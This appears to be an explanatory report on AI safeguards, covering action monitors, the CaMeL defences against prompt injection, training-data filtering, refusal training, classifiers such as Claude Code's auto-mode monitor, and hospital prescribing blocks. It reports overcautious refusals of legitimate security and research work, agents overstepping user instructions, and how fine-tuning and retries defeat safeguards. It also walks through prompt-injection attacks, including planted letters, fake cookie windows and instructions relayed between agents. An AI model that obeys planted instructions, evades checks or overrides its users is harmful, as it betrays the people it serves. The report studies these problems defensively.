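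An action monitor needs the most careful placement. Baracaldo describes the traditional design, which has three separate parts. An enforcement point intercepts each request, a decision point compares it with the rules, and a separate store holds the rules so that staff can change them without modifying the agent. Under the hospital's limit of four methotrexate doses a month, the enforcement point would intercept a request for a fifth dose and the decision point would refuse it. If the agent can also email the pharmacy to ask for the drug, the monitor has to cover email too. The monitor will also apply the wrong limit if the record lists the wrong disease.

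### The difference between a warning and a block

A trade at the London arm of the bank Citigroup shows how much a cap's effect depends on its details. The trade involved ordinary trading software, not a language model, but Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) investigated it closely enough to trace what each safeguard stopped.

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader who wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for value. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), this created $444 billion of orders in 349 stocks. The trader checked the value, but the field they checked relied on a data feed that was down that day. The software used a price of −1 instead, so the field showed −58,000,000, and the trader saw the digits they expected.

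The software's hard blocks cancelled an order, and no trader could override them. Its soft blocks only displayed a warning. The mistaken basket set off 711 alerts, of which the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 as hard blocks. The alerts appeared in a single window that showed 18 lines at a time, and the trader chose "Override soft warnings" instead of "Cancel all" without scrolling down. Another window then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

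| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Created by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Went ahead after the trader dismissed the warnings | 291 | $196 billion |
| Of these, rejected by the next system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

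The trading algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest after 14 minutes. An index of European shares had fallen by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

The hard blocks stopped every order that reached their limits, but the main block limited each single-stock order to $2 billion and did not limit the value of the whole basket. The average order in the mistaken basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so most passed. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard cap on the value of a whole basket since 2013, and it was set at $4 billion by the time of the mistake. The London desk had no such cap, and the FCA concluded that one would have stopped the entire basket.

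London did have a soft block at $100 million for the whole basket. Missing market data affected that block too, so its warning showed only that the software couldn't find the total, and the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to read it. A hard limit needs a rule for missing data too, and the safest rule is to refuse any trade of unknown size.

Other limits were too loose or didn't apply. One suspended sales of a stock whose price had moved by 15% since the order. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and nobody had reviewed it since. Another would have cancelled orders larger than 95% of a stock's normal daily trading, but it covered only orders sent straight to the market, not those routed through the algorithm. According to the FCA, it too would have stopped the whole basket if it had applied.

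People elsewhere in the bank also had a chance to intervene. One team received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and escalated none of them. Another team, whose software had filtered out most of its alerts, sent an email about the trade 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled it.

Within two weeks, Citigroup had added the $4 billion basket cap in London, cut the limit for each stock to $250 million, returned the price limit to 5% and extended the 95% rule. The basket cap blocks any basket above $4 billion, but a mistaken basket of $3.9 billion, 67 times what the trader intended to sell, would still pass that check. A cap low enough to catch every error of that kind would also block many genuine trades, so banks also use warnings. But warnings rely on human review, and in this case the reviewer was the trader who had just made the mistake.

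### Keeping untrusted text from choosing the actions

Permissions and caps limit the harm an agent can do, but an attacker may still control what it does within those limits. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a letter in a patient's file. The agent's model receives the user's request and that text as one stream and may follow instructions from either.

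CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, prevents this by splitting the work between two models. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a privileged model receives the user's request, but never the untrusted text, and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts what the plan needs, but it has no tools and can't send instructions to the privileged model. An interpreter runs the program step by step.

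Suppose a doctor asks the hospital's agent to summarise a specialist's letter and send the summary to the patient's family doctor. The privileged model might write this plan:

1. Fetch the latest specialist letter.
2. Have the quarantined model summarise it.
3. Look up the family doctor's address in the hospital's directory.
4. Send the summary to that address.

If the letter contains a hidden instruction to email the whole record to a stranger, the quarantined model may be fooled, but the plan has no step that sends the record anywhere. Untrusted text cannot add an action to the plan as long as the doctor's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy and the interpreter sticks to the plan.

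The hidden line could still corrupt the summary, for instance by changing "weekly" to "daily". CaMeL therefore also labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each action, a short rule checks the labels and allows or blocks the action. A rule could block the sending of patient data to an address taken from a letter, but the labels can't show whether a summary is accurate.

Untrusted text can also affect which part of a plan runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Such an agent's plan has to cover many situations, such as a window asking about cookies. An attacker can put a fake cookie window inside an advertisement, and the agent will follow its plan exactly, click on the window and land on the attacker's site. Labels do little to prevent this, because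 a click has no fixed meaning that a rule could check.

The labels can have gaps, too. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes one in CaMeL. A program can start with a note that says "rich" and erase it only if the customer's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program never touches the note, so CaMeL doesn't mark it as secret, even though its presence reveals this. An email that depends on the note can then go out. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with a machine-checked proof that secret or untrusted data can't influence the rest of a program without leaving a label. The one exception is that whether a program finishes can still reveal information. In a set of banking tasks, two of 1,296 attacks on their agent succeeded.

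CaMeL was designed for one agent, and its guarantee can fail when several work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each used CaMeL: one to read a database of job applicants, one to send messages and one to coordinate. They planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The coordinating agent correctly treated the database text as untrusted, but it pasted a summary of that text into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the coordinator's request as a trusted instruction, so it sent the email.

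Their successor, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on something a tool returned, and the labels travel with the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues tried 949 attacks on each of five models:

| Protection | Average share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent separately | 0.2% |
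| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

The absence of successful attacks is limited evidence, because one of the models resisted every attack without any protection, and a determined attacker might find better attacks. The design is stronger evidence. If the interpreter works as described, no wording, however clever, can move untrusted text into the instruction channel.

CaMeL checks its rules just before each action, so an agent whose plan lacks a required approval may work for an hour before the interpreter stops it. Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, checks the plan before anything runs. It converts the program into a map of every path it could take and tests rules such as "the agent never disconnects a computer unless the security team has approved it". It can also test for things that must happen eventually, such as closing every ticket the agent opens, which a check on one action at a time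 can't do. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT reports that path to the privileged model so it can repair the plan. To simplify loops, the map includes some paths the program could never take, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans.

All these designs make agents less useful, because the privileged model has to plan for data it can't see. A task such as "do whatever this email asks" is impossible by design, since the steps are in the untrusted text. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 points and less than one. Those tests left out the rules about labels. In Garby and colleagues' banking tasks, turning those rules on halved the number that CaMeL completed.

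## How reliable are trained refusals and automatic filters?

Many policies are too fuzzy for a fixed rule to enforce. No list of words or actions separates a virology lesson from help with a weapon. For these policies, developers use learned constraints. They can keep dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, or have a second model check inputs, outputs or actions. Determined users can sometimes get past any of these.

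The protection also depends on who holds the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. If a company publishes them, people can run the model without its filters, as they can with openly released image tools. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on text they choose.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text relevant to biological weapons. Their filter first searched each document for listed terms such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents contained fewer than two and passed immediately. The strictest version of the filter removed all the others. A gentler version sent some of them to a small trained classifier, which cleared almost half of the documents it checked. If the classifier was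 right, the word list alone would have removed much harmless science. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and even the strict filter caused no measurable loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

To measure what the models knew, the researchers asked about related but harmless biology. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on relevant text. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of this on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles that nobody had chosen for this purpose quickly undid those later safeguards, but not the effects of filtering.

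The fine-tuning took only 17 hours on two chips, so computing costs wouldn't stop a serious attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable text may be harder to get, because the documents and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to prepare.

Later experiments used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual medical words and phrases from the training data. The largest model filtered this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power. Both methods worked better on larger models, but the largest had only 1.8 billion weights, far fewer than a leading commercial model.

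Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found filtering much easier to undo. They counted how much medical text each filtered model needed before it could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model of the same size, about a billion weights:

| Protection | Medical text needed to undo it (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Removing documents | 100,000 |
| Removing documents, then training the finished model to "forget" medicine | 150,000 |
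| Removing individual words and phrases | 230,000 |
| Removing documents and suppressing medical knowledge throughout training | 2,090,000 |

The suppression in the last row adds one training step after every 50 ordinary ones to make the model worse at predicting the medical documents that the filter removed. This made filtering 20 times harder to undo, but undoing it still took only two million tokens, about 0.01% of the text used to train the model.

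The two studies measured different things, which may help explain why one figure is 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, and the one in *Deep Ignorance* is 300 million. A model may learn to predict the vocabulary and style of medical articles long before it can answer difficult questions about them. Also, an unfiltered model of this size probably knows little medicine, so a filtered one has less to catch up on. A developer therefore can't rely on a durability figure from another study, and has to try to restore the dangerous knowledge in its own model.

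Filtering can also produce a kind of false block, in which a model loses knowledge its developer wanted to keep. All four protections in the table made the model worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine, and affected general knowledge much less. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences for models with public weights, but notes that researchers have not yet established which training text produces which abilities.

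Developers of biological models use the same approach. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Other researchers later improved some of the model's potentially dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on those genomes.

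Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models could use it. Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for habits. Models trained without abusive text can still produce abuse, and the researchers suspect this is because abuse doesn't require precise facts. The hospital's methotrexate error is closer to a habit. A model that had never seen a wrong prescription might still write "daily", because many other drugs are taken daily.

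### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training changes how a model responds to requests for harmful information, but doesn't remove that information from the model. In the method described earlier, people mark the better of two responses, and for a harmful request the better one is usually a refusal. Refusal training adds almost no computation once the model is in use, because there is no second model to run.

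Anthropic reported in its August 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1 (a report on the model's safety tests) that the model gave harmless responses to 98.76% of requests that broke Anthropic's rules. It wrongly refused 0.08% of acceptable requests, though the margin of error included zero. Those rates give a d′ of about 5.4, compared with 2.9 for the pharmacist in the earlier illustration. A year later, Anthropic said Claude Opus 5 had a high rate of harmless responses and one of the lowest rates of wrongful refusal among recent models.

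Even such low error rates produce many mistakes at scale. Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. At Opus 4.1's rates, it would give about 12 harmful answers and wrongly refuse about 800 harmless requests, so nearly half of its refusals would be mistakes. The rates also come from one set of single-turn test requests, and a harder set would give different rates.

Developers can reduce harmful answers by making a model refuse more readily. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests related to cybersecurity much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more legitimate ones.

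Refusals offer little protection once the weights are public. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes an argument that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a few hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident, so a hospital that downloads a model and fine-tunes it on its own records should test the refusals again afterwards.

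### Filters on inputs and outputs

Uber uses a classifier to check both the requests to customer-facing assistants and the assistants' responses. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Persona Guardrail* that each assistant has a written description of the requests it should handle and another of those it should reject. Before letting the classifier block anything, the company runs it on real traffic, which reveals legitimate requests that the descriptions left out.

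On the Uber team's own test, this filter had a wrongful approval rate of 4.7% and an overall accuracy of 95.9%, compared with 25.0% and 85.7% for a general-purpose language model doing the same job. Pal and colleagues describe false blocks in production as very rare. Customers have to wait for both checks, so the filter has to be fast. It doesn't inspect what the assistant does between the request and the response, so an assistant that cancelled the wrong booking and then wrote a polite confirmation could pass both checks.

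For its most capable models, Anthropic has chosen filters that err on the side of blocking. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a less capable model answer queries on some dangerous topics. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that these safeguards are triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. Although that figure includes correct triggers, it suggests that false blocks could be common. If 4% of sessions triggered the filter and only one session in 1,000 was harmful, at least 97% of the triggers would be mistakes.

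Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the next version had fewer false blocks than Fable 5 had at launch, but also a wider safety margin, because the new model was better at hacking. The margin affects ordinary work. According to a developer's blog post, *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), Anthropic's own results show that the cybersecurity filters lowered the model's score by 5.1 points on a set of computing tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

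Anthropic also reports finding no evidence of a bypass it would rate as critical in that version's safeguards. This is weaker evidence than a catch rate because it depends on how hard people looked.

The filters would block some legitimate security and medical research, so Anthropic offers the same model with looser safeguards, under the name Mythos, to organisations it has vetted. It continues this arrangement with its latest models (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). For those customers, vetting replaces part of the built-in safeguards, though neither control would work if Anthropic published the model's weights.

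### A classifier that approves an agent's commands

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode replaces most permission requests with an action monitor that uses a trained classifier. Fixed rules allow file reads and other actions that can't change anything, as well as edits inside the project, which the user can inspect later. The classifier checks the rest, including operating system commands and requests to outside services.

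Anthropic's classifier receives only the user's messages and the exact actions that the agent proposes. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations because a persuasive one might get a bad command approved. It also hides the files and web pages that the agent has read, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. So if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that name or invented it. But giving the classifier everything made it worse at detecting agents that had overstepped their instructions, and giving it only the actions made it block things that users had plainly asked for.

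The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, the second stage reasons through the case and can overrule it. Anthropic tested an earlier version on three sets of actions:

| | Safe actions blocked (10,000 real ones) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real ones) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented ones) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
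| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In a session with 500 checks, the first stage alone would wrongly block more than 40 safe actions, while the two stages together would block about two. However, the two stages together also let more dangerous actions through. For overreaching actions, their d′, a measure of how well they separate these actions from safe ones, is about 3.6. Because the sample included only 52 overreaching actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

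In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change, for example, hasn't asked it to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to prevent these mistakes, but the drawbacks of every fix outweighed its benefits.

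Anthropic has since barred the classifier from ever approving commands that send code or secrets to an outside destination. Users who want to do this have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves, and organisations can add forbidden categories of their own. Anthropic calls these rules "hard denies", but they are still learned constraints, because a trained model has to recognise that a command would leak data. The earlier version of the classifier failed to do this for 5.7% of the invented leaks.

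When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so after a false block it usually just has to try again. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission, or stops if it is running without a user.

Without such a limit, an agent could keep trying until a dangerous action got through, and three attempts may be enough. If the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each dangerous action, it would have a 43% chance of missing at least one of three. The real figure is probably lower, because the classifier is likely to give similar actions the same label.

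### How the classifier did in outside tests

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test a classifier by inserting invented attacks into records of real coding work. Apollo showed Anthropic some of the attacks that the classifier had missed, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then retested it with the original attacks and a set that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

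The unseen attacks are the better test, because Anthropic could have fixed the others one by one. The improved classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If its miss rate on these attacks also started at 12%, it fell to about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. However, Anthropic doesn't give false-block rates from before and after the change. A classifier can lower its miss rate just by blocking more, although extra information should help it tell good actions from bad.

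The 7% and 17% figures don't measure the share of harmful actions that the classifier misses in normal use. Apollo designed its attacks to succeed, and the 52 overreaching actions came from agents trying to be helpful. In the planted-command test that people mostly failed, the classifier missed 11%. Miss rates are a fair way to compare two products only if both were tested on the same actions.

Another test shows why a comparison without the classifier is necessary. Trajectory Labs, also working for Anthropic, made 720 attempts to hijack agents through planted instructions, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with no permission checks, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, or less than one success in 720 attempts. Because the models resisted nearly all of the attacks without the classifier, the test provides very little evidence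 of how much the classifier helped.

### Is the classifier safer than asking the user?

Anthropic compared flagged sessions from real work and found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of those using the classifier and 6.3% of those using manual approval. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale, on which 7 meant harm such as deleting records from a live database and 10 meant harm such as leaking all of a company's code.

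The two groups may not be comparable, though, because users chose their own mode. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose Anthropic's safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of classifier sessions. Out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, 63 manual sessions and 72 classifier sessions would then contain serious harm, and manual approval would look slightly safer. The classifier loses its advantage if the system flags classifier sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. That could happen, because agents in auto mode work for longer without interruption and take more actions that might be flagged.

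Longer sessions also give an agent more chances to do harm, so comparing harm per action might favour the classifier more strongly than comparing it per session. The grading could also have affected the result, because the model that judged how explicitly the user had asked for each harmful action may not have counted clicking "approve" as asking. It might then have graded some harm in manual sessions as unrequested even though the user knew what the command would do.

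The figures are therefore consistent with a large safety benefit but don't establish one. From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans, including for people who had never chosen a mode. It could get better evidence by comparing all of those people's work, flagged or not, before and after the switch, which would remove much of the self-selection.

The planted-command experiment doesn't have that problem, because people and the classifier judged the same commands. But it compares the classifier with typical users, not with someone who reads every command. Anthropic says that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review each action, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also recommended running the agent in an isolated environment,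 where a hard limit would contain some of the damage if the classifier missed a harmful command.

### Why Anthropic paused new releases

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced ones, until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. The classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as Johnson (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that this separate delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment.

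The pause implies that a filter can become inadequate without getting worse. Suppose people make 1,000 serious attempts at misuse a year and the filter misses 5% of them, so 50 succeed. If each success with a new model could do ten times as much damage, the filter could miss at most 0.5% to keep the total harm the same. Anthropic evidently didn't think refusal training would make up the difference.

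A company that publishes its weights has to make this judgement without counting on filters. Anthropic can wait, improve its classifiers and then release the model, or offer it sooner to organisations it has vetted. Waiting costs it sales, so a delay is some evidence that it found a real weakness. But outsiders can judge whether the improved filters are good enough only if Anthropic publishes the catch rate it requires, the attacks it tested and the number of harmless requests it had to block.

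## What do built-in constraints get wrong that a person could get right?

A better classifier can miss fewer harmful outputs and block fewer harmless ones, but for some policies no software can eliminate both kinds of error. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves which policies those are. Most of the harm constraints do in practice has more ordinary causes, such as a badly chosen rule or a patient the rule's writers didn't consider.

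### Which policies no filter can enforce perfectly

The theorem uses five terms:

- policy: the set of all outputs that someone wants to forbid
- guard: a program that examines a prompt and an output and always reaches a verdict, either block or pass
- exact guard: a guard that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one
- full model: a model that can produce any finite string of characters, given some prompt and some sequence of random choices
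- decidable policy: a policy for which some algorithm can take any string and correctly determine, in a finite number of steps, whether the policy forbids it

Amer and colleagues prove that a full model can have an exact guard if the policy is decidable, but not if it is undecidable. Avoiding only one kind of mistake is easy: a guard that blocks everything lets no forbidden output through, and a guard that blocks nothing never stops a permitted one.

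If an algorithm can decide the policy, running it on every output gives an exact guard. For the converse, suppose someone has an exact guard and wants to know whether the policy forbids a particular string. They can try every combination of prompt and random choices in turn until the model produces that string, which must happen eventually because the model is full. They then give the guard that prompt and string, and its verdict shows whether the policy forbids the string. This works for any string, so the policy must be decidable.

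For an undecidable policy, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, adding a list of corrections would make it exact, and no exact guard can exist. A guard that lets nothing forbidden through must therefore block infinitely many permitted outputs. Using a language model as the guard doesn't help. Adding randomness doesn't either, because any randomized guard will be wrong at least half the time on some output.

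A list of banned phrases is a decidable policy, since software can scan the text once for the phrases. The hospital's limit of 20 mg of methotrexate a week is also decidable. Many of the policies that Baracaldo calls strict are decidable too, but a policy can be precisely defined and still be undecidable.

Suppose the hospital's AI writes programs, and the hospital wants to forbid any program that would ever delete a patient's record. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will stop or run for ever. For any program P, we can write another that simulates P without touching the records, then deletes a record if P stops. A guard that could always tell whether a program will delete a record could therefore determine whether any program P stops, so no such guard exists.

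Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no algorithm can enforce a policy that forbids every false statement of arithmetic and no true one. But if the statements involve only addition and not multiplication, an algorithm can sort the true from the false.

### Why a monitor of actions can be exact

An action monitor can let a program run and stop it just before it deletes a record, so it doesn't have to predict what the program will do. If the program never tries to delete a record, the monitor never interferes. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor is exact if someone has listed the harmful actions and the monitor can detect and stop every action.

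This advantage disappears when the harm comes from handing over text. Suppose the program writes a second program and sends it to another hospital. Writing and sending a file are ordinary actions, so the monitor would have to judge the second program by its text, which is the undecidable problem again. The other hospital can still stop a deletion if it monitors the second program as it runs, but nobody can monitor what a patient does after reading medical advice at home.

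### What the theorem does not show

Real models have a maximum output length, so their possible outputs are finite in number and they are not full. An exact guard for such a model always exists in principle, because it could be a list of verdicts, one for each possible output. However, if the policy is undecidable, no general method can construct that guard from the length limit.

The theorem also doesn't give an error rate. A guard's infinitely many mistakes may all be on outputs that nobody will ever see. For any fixed pattern of use and any error rate above zero, some guard blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than that rate. It takes a large, finite set of common outputs, allows the permitted ones, and blocks everything else. Finding that guard may be hard, but the theorem gives no reason to think that filters can't be good enough for ordinary use.

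Attackers don't follow the ordinary pattern of use. Let α be the share of uses that come from attackers, σ the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the smallest loss that this causes. The expected loss per use is then at least

α × σ × λ.

Suppose one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, 1% of attacks succeed, and each success costs at least $1 million. The expected loss is then at least $1 per use, no matter how rarely the guard makes mistakes with other users. This is also true for decidable policies.

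Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by restricting the programs the model writes. If every program must finish within a number of steps that software can calculate from the program's text, the hospital can run each one in a sandbox and see whether it deletes anything. Rules about a program's format don't help unless they also limit what the program can compute.

None of this shows that a human reviewer would do better, because a programmer reading the same code has no known way to solve Turing's problem either. The theorem is a reason to distrust anyone who promises to enforce an undecidable policy perfectly. Amer and colleagues recommend that such policies instead state a tolerated error rate for a given use and kind of attacker. Someone then has to decide whether it is worse to let more harm through or to block more legitimate work, and they can't work that out mathematically.

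### A block that delayed treatment

A hospital trial of ordinary prescribing software shows the harm of blocking too much most clearly. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. At the University of Pennsylvania's hospital, pharmacists already phoned doctors who ordered both. Researchers replaced the phone call with a "nearly hard stop", as Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*.

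In August 2006, the researchers randomly assigned almost 2,000 clinicians at two hospitals, most of them junior doctors, to the block or to the usual phone call. When a clinician in the first group ordered one of the drugs for a patient already taking the other, the software refused the order, with a message calling the combination "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Clinicians who thought their patient needed both had to either phone the pharmacy or state on screen that they were using the antibiotic to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They used the on-screen exception for only seven alerts.

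| | Nearly hard stop | Pharmacist's phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts (not displayed in the phone-call group) | 194 | 148 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts after which the clinician did not repeat the order within 10 minutes | 57% | 14% |

If clinicians facing the block had behaved like the others, they would have dropped about 26 orders. They dropped 111.

But the researchers also found that treatment had suffered for four patients in the first group. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, never got it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. The university's ethics board ended the trial after six months. At first the board had the opposite concern. It was so sure the block would work that it questioned whether a trial that left some patients without it was ethical.

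The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. Four of 52 patients is about 8%, but with so few patients the true rate could be from 2% to 19%. The main result is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers counted an order as a success if the clinician didn't repeat it within 10 minutes. An order would therefore count as a success even if the clinician gave up on a drug the patient needed. The effect was also strongest in the first three months, then steadily declined.

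The pharmacists' low figure is just as hard to interpret. Doctors may have ignored the pharmacists' calls, or they may have persuaded the pharmacists that the patient needed both drugs. According to Penn Medicine, the university's hospital group, about 300 of its patients a year still received both, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. After the trial, the hospitals went back to phone calls.

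Whether the block did more good than harm depends on how often it stopped the wrong orders. Let w be the share of blocked orders that were right for the patient, b the average harm from blocking one of those, and a the average harm prevented by blocking one of the others. The block does more good than harm as long as

w < a/(a + b).

If losing a needed drug is five times as harmful as getting a wrong combination, the block is worthwhile only if fewer than one in six of the orders it stops are right. The trial can't supply these numbers. Strom and Schinnar say someone would have to review the records of the patients who received both drugs to learn how many were harmed.

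For some drugs, w is close to zero. Strom told HCPLive, a medical news site, that hard alerts should be used "extremely judiciously". He gave the example of a doctor prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman. In that case, the doctor is unlikely to have a good reason to override the block.

The trial is also unusual. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, and almost all reported that alerts improved prescribing. Most of the studies that looked at patients' health also found that it benefited. The review covers several kinds of alert, including ones that doctors can dismiss, so it doesn't show that hard blocks are usually safe. But it is evidence against the claim that computer checks generally do more harm than good.

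### Wrong rules, missing facts and unforeseen cases

The same review mentions an alert meant to shorten the course of preventive antibiotics after heart surgery. Surgical wound infections rose after the alert was introduced. Something else may have caused the rise, but if the alert did, the rule was wrong, and doctors who always followed it would have done the most harm. As with the unequal pain relief, a person checking one prescription at a time might not have noticed the problem.

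In other cases, the rule is right but the software lacks the facts. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* reports a trial of alerts for apixaban and rivaroxaban, two newer drugs that prevent clots. Sixteen of 243 alerts (6.6%) were false because the patient's record was incomplete. A doctor who has just spoken to the patient may know what is missing and can then safely dismiss the alert. If the software had blocked those 16 orders, the doctor would have had to correct the record first or find a way round the block.

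Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system, MIDAS, to find people who had claimed benefits fraudulently, but its procedure didn't allow for suspects who never saw its questionnaire. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how MIDAS sent the questionnaire, often to a mailbox that nobody was checking, and charged suspects with fraud. If they didn't respond, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit later found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% when a human reviewer took part.

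MIDAS made its own decisions instead of limiting another system's, but a constraint can fail in the same way, because a fixed procedure treats someone who never saw the letter like someone who ignored it. The comparison with human review is rough, since the people may have reviewed different kinds of case. Still, 44% of the reviewers' findings were wrong, so they were not a reliable safeguard. The state later agreed to involve a person in every fraud decision.

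The prevalence effect makes reviewers likely to miss an unusual case, but they can often work out what to do once somebody points it out. Michigan's claimants knew that they hadn't received a letter, so they needed a person they could tell more than they needed someone to reread the system's files.

### When filters respond to words

Learned constraints can also block harmless requests that look like harmful ones. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in defending computer systems. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. The model built with the most emphasis on safety refused 19.5%, and an open-source model refused 6.6%. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of requests that meant the same thing without those words.

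Explicit statements that the work was authorised did not remove the effect. An attacker could make the same statement, so ignoring it is not unreasonable. The competition organiser could find out whether the statement was true by checking a list of participants, but the model could not.

Patro maintains a widely used program that measures gene activity. In *Fable is not a useful model* (2026), he describes asking Claude Fable 5 to help rewrite it in another programming language. The safety classifier immediately rejected the request and offered to pass it to an older model. A biologist who read the request would have seen that it was a programming job. Patro eventually got the program rewritten, but the block delayed and frustrated him. This is one researcher's account, and he was annoyed when he wrote it.

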